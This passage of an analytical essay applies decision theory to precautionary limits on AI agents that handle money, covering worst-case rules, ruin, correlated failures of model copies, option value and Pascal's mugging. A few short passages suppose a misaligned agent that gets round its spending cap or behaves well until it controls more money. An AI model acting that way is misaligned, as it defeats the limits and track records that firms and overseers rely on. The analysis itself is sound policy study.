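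Sunstein grants that pure uncertainty is unusual but says it does arise, for example at the start of a pandemic or with a new technology. He also considers waiting for better information, since the probabilities may become measurable over time, but warns that delay can cause serious harm.

The rarity objection would matter less if the case for focusing on the worst outcome did not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two possible grounds for that case: ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, and risk-avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are precise. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. A risk-avoidant firm would still give extra weight to the emptied account after learning exactly how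 often agents empty accounts.

### How much weight the worst outcome needs

Sunstein concludes that the choice should depend largely on how much worse the worst outcome is than other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. He illustrates this with two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities.

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 |

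The worst-case rule favours the first option, whose worst outcome is 1 better than the second's but whose best outcome is 5 worse. Sunstein says that this choice may be unreasonable if 15 is much better than 10 and −5 is hardly better than −6, and reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

A rule that counts both outcomes makes the trade-off exact. Let α be the weight on the worst outcome and 1 − α the weight on the best. The first option then scores 10(1 − α) − 5α, or 10 − 15α, and the second scores 15(1 − α) − 6α, or 15 − 21α. The first is better only when 6α is greater than 5, so the worst outcome must get more than 5/6 of the weight. In general, if the safer option gives up b in the best outcome and gains w in the worst, it wins when

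α > b/(b + w).

This assumes that the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter. If an outcome of −6 means death, −6 is the wrong number.

Rawls's second condition is that b is small and his third is that w is large, so the formula gives a low threshold, and even an optimist would choose the safer option. Sunstein gives an opposite case, a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. The worst-case rule would ban it, but by the formula, a ban makes sense only if the worst outcome gets more than 99.5% of the weight.

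The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed a weighted rule of this kind for environmental policy. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, calls it the α-precautionary principle and puts the cost of doing nothing at

αH_W + (1 − α)H_B,

where H_W is the harm in the worst case and H_B the harm in the best. As in the calculation above, α is the weight on the worst case, so a pessimist chooses a high α, and at α = 1 the principle becomes the ordinary worst-case rule. Officials have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be. Farber suggests that a central office could set standard values of α, so that one agency is not much more fearful than another.

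The principle recommends large spending on climate change at almost any α. If the worst case costs $1 trillion, the best case costs nothing and α is 0.5, avoiding the danger is worth $500 billion. Farber then takes the worst case to be the end of civilisation, at $1 quadrillion, assumes that the best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming, and lowers α to 0.01. Avoiding the danger is still worth about $9 trillion. (Farber relies on an estimate of world consumption of 10^16 dollars, which is $10 quadrillion, so the answer should be about $99 trillion.) Once the analysis includes an outcome as bad as the end of civilisation, the choice of α makes little practical difference, and the recommendation depends almost entirely on whether that outcome is plausible enough to include.

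Farber reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology, because its best case may include new cancer treatments and cheap clean water. Farber would let research continue, fund safety studies, and restrict uses that expose the public until more is known. AI agents resemble nanotechnology in that their best-case benefits and worst-case harms may both be very large.

Farber also links the principle to fat tails. Records seldom contain the most extreme events, so analysts cannot tell how quickly the tail of a distribution thins out, and this uncertainty is itself a reason to expect more extreme losses. Farber suggests cutting the tail off at some plausible worst case and giving that case heavy weight to stand in for the worse outcomes left out. This avoids infinite expected losses, but where to make the cut is another judgement.

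With one best and one worst outcome, α enters the sum exactly as a probability would, so a sceptic may argue that it is one. Farber describes α as a balance between hopes and fears, which is an attitude and needs no evidence. But Farber also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who allows that a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible may influence α. Someone who raises α after reading about a series of accidents is treating it at least partly as a probability.

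Neither α nor the worst-case rule determines how a society should divide a limited budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. It could eliminate each one, but at a high cost. If it follows the worst-case rule, it may spend its whole budget on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for extremely bad events that are almost certain to happen.

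### Precaution as an argument for regulating AI

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, applies the worst-case rule to AI. He argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* object to basing policy on risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that regulators have long acted on such risks in pandemics and genetic modification. In September 2024 he called California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

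Tokson relies on two arguments that don't fit together perfectly. He defends the experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. If that figure is usable, expected loss already justifies regulation, and the worst-case rule adds little. If the figure is too weak to use, the rule is needed, but someone must then show that Rawls's second condition holds, which Tokson doesn't try to do. He concedes that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms, so for him, too, the worst outcome alone doesn't settle the question.

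Druzin and colleagues argue for a legal duty of precaution that applies even to risks whose existence scientists dispute. They count AI's threat to human survival among these risks. Waiting for proof may be fatal. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said of climate change in 1991.

The legal argument starts from treaties and court rulings that have extended the precautionary principle from the environment to public health. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for example, held that a state's duty of diligence applies once there are plausible indications of a risk. The argument also rests on the human right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and it has since considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Druzin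 and colleagues infer that states must also act against an uncertain threat from AI. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty falls on governments and includes supervising what companies do.

The inference can be challenged at several points, and Druzin and colleagues cite some of the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. Some scholars limit the principle to environmental matters. Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to prove that their products are safe, but they acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty in 2010.

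They hold that precautions must be cost-effective but need not pass a cost-benefit test, and they cite Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle in support. A cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way to reach a goal but does not assess whether the goal is worth the cost. Sunstein's 2024 paper supports this position less than the earlier book does, because it makes the loss from precaution one of its two central questions. Even if the duty exists, states may choose how to fulfil it, for instance by licensing and supervision, so it does not specifically require a spending cap or an ownership ban.

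### Which limits pass Rawls's second condition

The second condition concerns what people give up, so it has to be tested separately for each limit. With the figures in the firm's table, capping the agent gives up $10,000 in the best case and saves $4,950,000 in the worst, so the cap is better than open access to the account whenever α is above 0.2%. Abandoning the agent gives up a further $190,000 in the best case and saves only another $50,000 in the worst, so it is better than the cap only when α is above 79%. The cap is the best choice for anyone whose pessimism lies between these values.

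The cap resembles a compromise that Sunstein takes from experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Most of their subjects chose to distribute goods so that the average was as high as possible while everyone was guaranteed a minimum, rather than maximizing only the average or only the minimum. The cap likewise limits how much the firm can lose and leaves the agent free to save money within that limit.

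Requiring approval for payments sacrifices little only if the agent makes few of them. The firm loses little from a ban on ownership, because the agent can still spend the firm's money, although supporters of *The Agent Economy* would see the ban as a much larger sacrifice. The second condition almost certainly fails for a government considering a ban on all autonomous economic systems, because many people care a great deal about the gains they would lose. Such a ban would need another defence, such as the claim that the worst outcome is so bad that the gains don't matter in comparison.

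Another drawback of using the plain worst-case rule to defend mild limits is that it gives no credit for making a catastrophe less likely. The firm's cap makes the worst outcome less bad because the example assumes that the cap always holds. If a misaligned system could get round the cap, the worst outcome would be the same with or without it, and a strict follower of the rule would have no reason to adopt it. They would have to choose between limits that cannot fail and not deploying the system at all.

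Farber's version avoids this, because α can weight whole models of the danger as well as single outcomes. Suppose a pessimistic model puts the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100, an optimistic model puts it at one in 100,000, and a limit that costs $1 billion a year would halve the probability in both. The limit would save an expected $50 billion a year under the pessimistic model and $50 million under the optimistic one, so it is worth its cost if the pessimistic model gets at least about 2% of the weight.

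## The case from irreversible loss and repeated exposure

The third argument for precautionary limits concerns losses that end a series of choices, so no later gain can make up for them. The arguments from expected loss and from the worst outcome can both treat a decision as a single choice, but an agent with access to the company account could empty it in any year. If it bankrupts the firm in the third year, the firm never gets the fourth year's savings. The chance of such a loss may be small each year, but the chance that it happens at some point grows with every year the agent has access.

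### Ruin and the limits of averaging

Ruin is a loss that leaves no possibility of recovery or further choice. A gambler who has lost everything can't return to the table, and an extinct species doesn't come back. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that risks of ruin to society as a whole fall outside ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

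Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent that saves $200,000 a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bankrupting its owner. In the first year the group saves about $200 million and loses, on average, one firm. An investor who owned all of them would be happy with that. But a single firm can't spread its risk this way, and neither can humanity. Over 1,000 years the firm would have a 63% chance of going bankrupt, after which it would save nothing more.

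Taleb and colleagues measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. They conclude that the strong form of the precautionary principle should apply only to risks of ruin, with near-certainty of safety as the standard of proof.

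Treating ruin as an infinite loss gives no reason to adopt a limit that only makes ruin less likely. If a limit cuts the probability of ruin from 1% to 0.01%, the expected loss is infinite both before and after. The argument favours only measures that remove the risk completely, and no measure removes every risk of extinction. The loss is also infinite only if the distant future is given the same weight as the present. At a discount rate of 5%, savings of $200,000 a year forever are worth $4 million today. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a bankruptcy that ends those savings lowers their value to about $3.92 million. If the firm would lose nothing but the savings, removing that risk is worth only about $80,000, even though bankruptcy is otherwise certain in the long run.

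Many people would refuse to discount human survival like this, and they may be right. But a large finite loss is enough for their purpose. Ruin destroys all the gains that would have followed, so the loss term of the break-even condition should include them.

### How small risks accumulate

If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, and exposures are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

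1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 9.5% over a century. Taleb and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin has the same reason to accept the next, and that the cumulative risk approaches certainty as exposures continue. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

Risk accumulates across agents as well as across years. If a million independent agents each have a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one that year is about 63%. A developer who judged each agent separately might consider one in a million an excellent safety record. Keeping the yearly risk to society at 0.1% would require lowering each agent's chance to about one in a billion.

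Repeated exposure makes a catastrophe almost certain only if p stays roughly constant. If the risk is 0.1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is less than 1%. Repetition is much less dangerous when people learn from each exposure how to make the next one safer. The formula therefore supports keeping the number of exposures low while the risk per exposure is high or unknown, rather than avoiding the activity forever.

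### Copies of one model

The 63% figure also depends on agents failing independently. Copies of one AI model don't, because they run on the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A flaw from training is present in every copy, and an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead others that receive it. A faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. Agents built on different models may also fail together if they trade with one another, because a forced sale by one lowers the price at which the next has to sell.

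Suppose a million agents each have a $50,000 cap, and each has a one in a million chance per year of wasting all of it. The table compares three ways those failures could be related. In the middle case, a shared flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of appearing, and it affects 1% of the agents.

| | Independent agents | Shared flaw in 1% of copies | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of any failure | 63% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
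| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss when something fails | Almost always $250,000 or less | $500 million | $50 billion |

Correlation makes failures rarer and larger but leaves the expected loss in money unchanged. Whether it makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how many agents must fail to cause one. If a single misaligned agent is enough, independent agents are more dangerous, and perfect correlation would lower the yearly probability of catastrophe from 63% to one in a million. A market collapse probably requires many agents to fail at once, which independent agents would almost never do but copies of one model could. It is therefore a mistake to combine the 63% with the size of a collapse, because the 63% assumes that agents fail independently and the collapse assumes that they fail together.

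Correlation also makes a good record less informative. A year without failures among a million independent agents amounts to a million tests, but if the agents are copies that all fail under the same conditions, it may amount to little more than one. Taleb and colleagues describe a similar error before the financial crash of 2008. Data from the 1980s onwards showed such stability that the period became known as "the great moderation", while financial firms were growing more dependent on one another and more likely to fail together.

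A cap on each agent does not limit how many agents fail at the same time. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading exposure equally over many sources of risk, and reducing the total where the sources are correlated. They illustrate the danger of concentration with the nineteenth-century potato famine, when farmers depended on a single crop. The equivalent for agents would be to cap the total money controlled by agents that run on the same model, or to require important markets to use several models.

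They also favour barriers that stop a shock from spreading, and warn that protective measures can create new systemic risks when they add new mechanisms. A central switch for freezing every agent's wallet would have this problem, because one false alarm, or one thief with access to the switch, could halt all the businesses that depend on agents.

### Which risks count

Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. Almost any activity carries some risk of ruin if one imagines a long enough chain of events, so a rule against all such risks would forbid nearly everything. In their example of crossing a road, a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic dies, but the error doesn't cause other people to die, and they may learn from it. By this test they allow nuclear power in small quantities, because the accidents are local and well studied, but not genetically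 modified crops.

The answer keeps the principle from being absurd, but it still depends on judgements of probability, as does Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. A new technology has no such record, so people can still disagree about whether the risk of agents bringing down the financial system is "genuine".

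Under this test, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fairly clearly the right way to choose between a card and a wallet for the firm's agent. An emptied account can ruin the firm and hurt its creditors, but the harm doesn't spread further. It might spread if a million firms give wallets to copies of the same model, so the ruin argument supports limits on scale and interconnection better than it supports a cap on any one agent.

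### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues obtain an infinite loss by defining ruin as permanent. The economist Martin Weitzman derived one from standard statistics. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents the result as a "Dismal Theorem", and the reasoning has four steps:

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of an extra dollar is C to the power of −η, where η is the curvature from the growth models above. At a curvature of 2, the dollar is worth 10,000 times as much if only 1% of consumption is left.
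2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Deep falls then become rarer faster than the value of a dollar rises, and the average value of a future dollar is finite.
3. In practice nobody knows the spread, and researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail.
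4. In this tail, the probability of a fall of size z in the logarithm of consumption shrinks only as a power of z, while the value of a dollar grows as e^(ηz). The exponential eventually outruns any power, so the average value of a future dollar is infinite.

More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount is enough.

The theorem applies only if the risk has a fat tail, the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and no prior knowledge bounds the loss. Weitzman stresses the last condition. If a risk affects only a small part of what a person or society owns, the loss has a natural bound and the theorem does not apply. The firm's agent, for example, can't lose more than the account holds unless it can borrow. Weitzman names runaway computer systems among half a dozen catastrophes to which the theorem might apply. He considers climate change more worrying,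 but admits that this might be little more than intuition.

Weitzman gets a finite answer, rather than a recommendation to spend everything on prevention, by setting a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation dies. The paper derives this minimum from what people would pay to reduce the chance of reaching it. With a 0.5% probability of a life-ending catastrophe and a curvature of 2, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe if survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per person. If survival is worth 100 times consumption per person, roughly what studies find for an individual's life, the figure is 33%. Nobody knows which value is right for a civilisation, and this uncertainty affects the result more than the discount rate that climate economists had been arguing about.

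This approach reaches some of the same conclusions as the worst-case rule while still using probabilities. Weitzman argues that a special dislike of unknown probabilities may be unnecessary, because under ordinary expected-utility theory people are already far more averse to a risk whose spread they have to estimate.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another leading economist of climate change, accepted that the theorem raises an important problem but disputed how widely it applies. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simpler version in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever the curvature is below k + 2. For example, it is finite with k = 1.5 and a curvature of 2.5, but not with k = 1 and a curvature of 3.5. A fat tail alone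 therefore doesn't make expected utility infinite. The result also depends on which quantity has the fat tail. Nordhaus gives consumption itself a fat tail, whereas Weitzman makes the much stronger assumption that its logarithm has one.

Nordhaus also rejects the idea that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of −1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when prevention would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman had anticipated this move. Any bound removes the infinity, but the answer may still be enormous and will depend on where the analyst sets the bound. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity shouldn't guide action, and Weitzman seems right that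 removing it doesn't make the calculation reliable. Weitzman (2011) later said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

A further objection, and the most important one for precautionary limits, is that the theorem contains no policies. A decision depends, as in the break-even condition, on how much a policy changes the expected loss. Nordhaus notes that if no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice among policies, however bad they are. Similarly, the theorem does not support capping the wallet of a system that steals what it needs. A limit that does hold bounds the loss, and the theorem's third condition has no such bound.

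Nordhaus also examined records of past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to trigger the theorem. That is some reassurance about wars and depressions, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that did not exist when those collapses happened.

### Limits as options

The argument from irreversible loss doesn't depend on infinite losses or fat tails. In the 1970s economists studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A society that preserves the land can still build later, but it can't get the wilderness back after building. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, preserving has an extra benefit, known as option value or quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that efficient policy in such cases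 will generally involve some restriction of the irreversible activity. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let agents own assets. If ownership is harmless, it will bring $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it will cost $150 billion in the second period. The government will find out which is true before the second period begins, but if agents already own assets by then, nobody can undo this in time to prevent the loss.

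| Policy | First period | Second period if harmless (90%) | Second period if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow ownership now | +$10bn | +$10bn | −$150bn | +$4bn |
| Ban now, decide again later | $0 | +$10bn | $0 | +$9bn |
| Ban permanently | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The government does better to wait than to allow ownership now, because waiting gives up $10 billion in the first period but avoids an expected loss of $15 billion in the second. If it thought it had to choose once and for all, it would allow ownership, because $4 billion is better than nothing. If it could withdraw ownership as soon as it learned of the danger, allowing ownership immediately would be worth $19 billion and it would have no reason to wait.

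Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies this reasoning to regulation. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for the option to prevent it later. The price is whatever the delay costs, $10 billion in this example, and it can be too high. If ownership instead brought $20 billion in the first period, the government should allow it at once.

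Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time has passed, so the word needs a narrower meaning. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Option value concerns the first. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats a change as irreversible in practice if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. The paper adds that this can happen when people's lives come to depend on a technology. Agents' ownership of assets could become irreversible in this way, even if no agent resisted reversal, if enough firms relied on suppliers owned only by agents.

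Limits can also become hard to reverse. Businesses that compete with agents would lobby to keep a ban, and a legislature may not return to the subject for years. Weitzman noticed the same symmetry in climate policy, where emitting greenhouse gases and investing heavily in carbon-free technology may both prove to be irreversible mistakes. In the example, suppose the government learns the truth with probability s, and manages to lift the ban after good news with probability r. Waiting is then worth 9 × s × r billion dollars, which is more than $4 billion only if s × r is above 4/9. At 65% for each, the product is 42%, and the government should allow ownership immediately. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for limits that are easy to lift, such as a spending cap that a firm can raise in an afternoon, than for a statutory ban.

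### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build the same ingredients into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of them can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

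αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector then cannot switch back to the old technology. The bracket is the present value of the losses to a sector that cannot switch back, where δ is the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates. If every sector could switch back, η and the whole right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

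In the model's illustration, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If it is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it if the disaster happened. The probability drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when so much of it lies far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. These results don't depend on risk aversion, since the planner in the model is risk-neutral.

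Without regulation, firms adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A tax on use can correct this, and so can what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely whether to adopt and the others wait until a set date. A sandbox for resources would let agents own assets in online retail, for example, well before they could do so in electricity supply or payment clearing.

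The slow timetable depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so delaying adoption does not slow learning. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* considers the case where regulators discover harms only through real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say that early adoption might help people learn, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

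How much we can learn from using agents probably depends on the type of harm, because use reveals mistaken orders much sooner than rare disasters. If 1,000 independent agents run for a year without a disaster, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 3 in 1,000 per agent per year. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million agent-years without a disaster, and more if the agents are copies of one model. Raising a cap in steps partly solves this problem, because each step shows how agents behave with a little more money. But if an agent is misaligned and would gain by behaving well until it controls more, its conduct with $50,000 is a poor guide to its conduct with $5 million.

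## The objection that very small probabilities should not decide

Under the arguments for limits, an improbable disaster can outweigh ordinary costs if it is bad enough, and there is no cap on how bad a hypothetical disaster can be. Suppose a limit costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by one in a quadrillion. It still meets the break-even condition if the catastrophe would cost more than $10^24. Critics reply that no decision should rest on a probability this small, however large the loss.

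### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid five dollars. That number is far larger than an exponential tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the probability that it is real isn't zero. On one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Adding another ^ to the number therefore reduces the threat's probability by a modest factor but increases the deaths by a vastly larger one.

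Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, and Pascal hands it over. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger uses published arguments about human extinction instead of magic. One estimate by Bostrom, quoted in Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), is that a future civilisation could support 10^52 lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, a limit that cost $1 billion would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 10^50.

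One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Bostrom's fictional Pascal puts the chance that a promise of 100 livres will be kept at 1 in 1,000, and the chance for a promise of 20,000 much lower. The reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and under Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor the probability doesn't fall that fast.

A better reply is that the usual reason for maximising expected value, that gains and losses average out over many choices, can fail when probabilities are very small. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer the policy of always choosing the highest expected value. But Pascal could take the mugger's deal once a second for 80 years and have only about a one in four million chance of ever receiving anything. Kosonen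 (2022) makes the same point in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* with a deal that brings almost certain torture. In such cases, a policy of refusing will almost certainly turn out best.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, is even more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging than expected loss is, because it ignores probabilities. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, find a similar weakness when a robot weighs several ethical theories, since maximin lets a theory that hardly anyone believes determine what the robot does.

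### A chain of gambles

The mugger exploits a disposition that philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. Kosonen adds a version for losses, which is the one that matters for limits. On that version, however small the probability, some catastrophe is bad enough that a society should accept a given certain loss, such as a tenth of its income, to avoid the risk.

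*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses an example to show why this view is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
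|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but a person who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Someone who endorses the whole chain is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because at that point no number of extra years makes up for a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive. The exact numbers don't matter, since a finite series of small enough steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero.

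The chain also works for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing $10 million seems worse than losing $1 million for certain, and a 99.8% chance of losing $100 million seems worse still. After a few more steps the losses would exceed all the money in the world, so the chain has to continue in lives or years of suffering. Anyone who agrees at every step and accepts transitivity should pay $1 million to remove a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of some enormous harm. Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity is, if anything, less plausible for harms than for benefits, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after many earlier years of suffering.

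### What it costs to escape

Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money.

The most natural form of timidity puts an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the limit. The limit then implies that a coin toss that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Hardly anyone would choose the first toss, so the limit conflicts with common judgment even when the probabilities are one half.

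Timidity also makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can influence. A timid theory must sometimes prefer n lives with probability p + q to n + N lives with probability p, even if N is a trillion times n and q is a trillionth of p. Now suppose that n lives will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever we do. We then choose between adding n lives with probability q and adding N lives with probability p. The theory doesn't rank the second option higher, even though it adds a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

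Fanaticism has serious problems too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n units of value, where n is the number of tosses. The expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who maximises it should prefer the game to any prize the game could pay. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory that satisfies basic dominance allows a similar gamble that is better than each of its own possible outcomes. They also show, under weak assumptions, that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any certain finite gain. Taleb and colleagues reach the corresponding result for losses when they count ruin as infinitely bad.

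Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues that the intuition against it is weak evidence, because people handle small probabilities badly. In experiments the paper cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. But people can also err in the other direction. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses an experiment in which subjects could earn $220,000 by swallowing one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. By expected value alone, refusing makes sense only if a life is worth more than $220 trillion, and some said they would refuse however many harmless pills there were. The paper uses a decision rule that gives catastrophe an extra weight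 that does not shrink with its probability. This rule describes the refusers well, but a regulator who followed it could easily be exploited by anyone who threatened a catastrophe, however improbable.

Another response is that no theory has to cover such cases. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, argues that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values become huge, and that people may then do without it, as they did for most of history. This advice is sensible for an individual facing such a choice but less useful to a legislature, because supporters and opponents of a limit will disagree about whether the stakes are large enough for the theory to fail.

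### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people discount small probabilities "down to zero before maximizing expected utility," as quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a related rule, but according to Wilkinson, his preferred version sets the threshold for discounting below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite. That version deals with the St Petersburg game but not with Pascal's mugging.

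*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 attempt to find a principled threshold, admits that the choice is partly arbitrary. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would exclude the 1 in 10 million chance that Posner's particle accelerator kills everyone, but a threshold of 1 in a billion would include it.

A more serious problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payment is so improbable that the rule ignores all of them. Real risks can be divided in the same way. If agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance that they cause it on any particular day is about 1 in 365,000. A regulator with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would act on the yearly risk but ignore all the daily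 risks. Similarly, a million independent agents, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, would all fall below this threshold, although together they are more likely than not to cause one.

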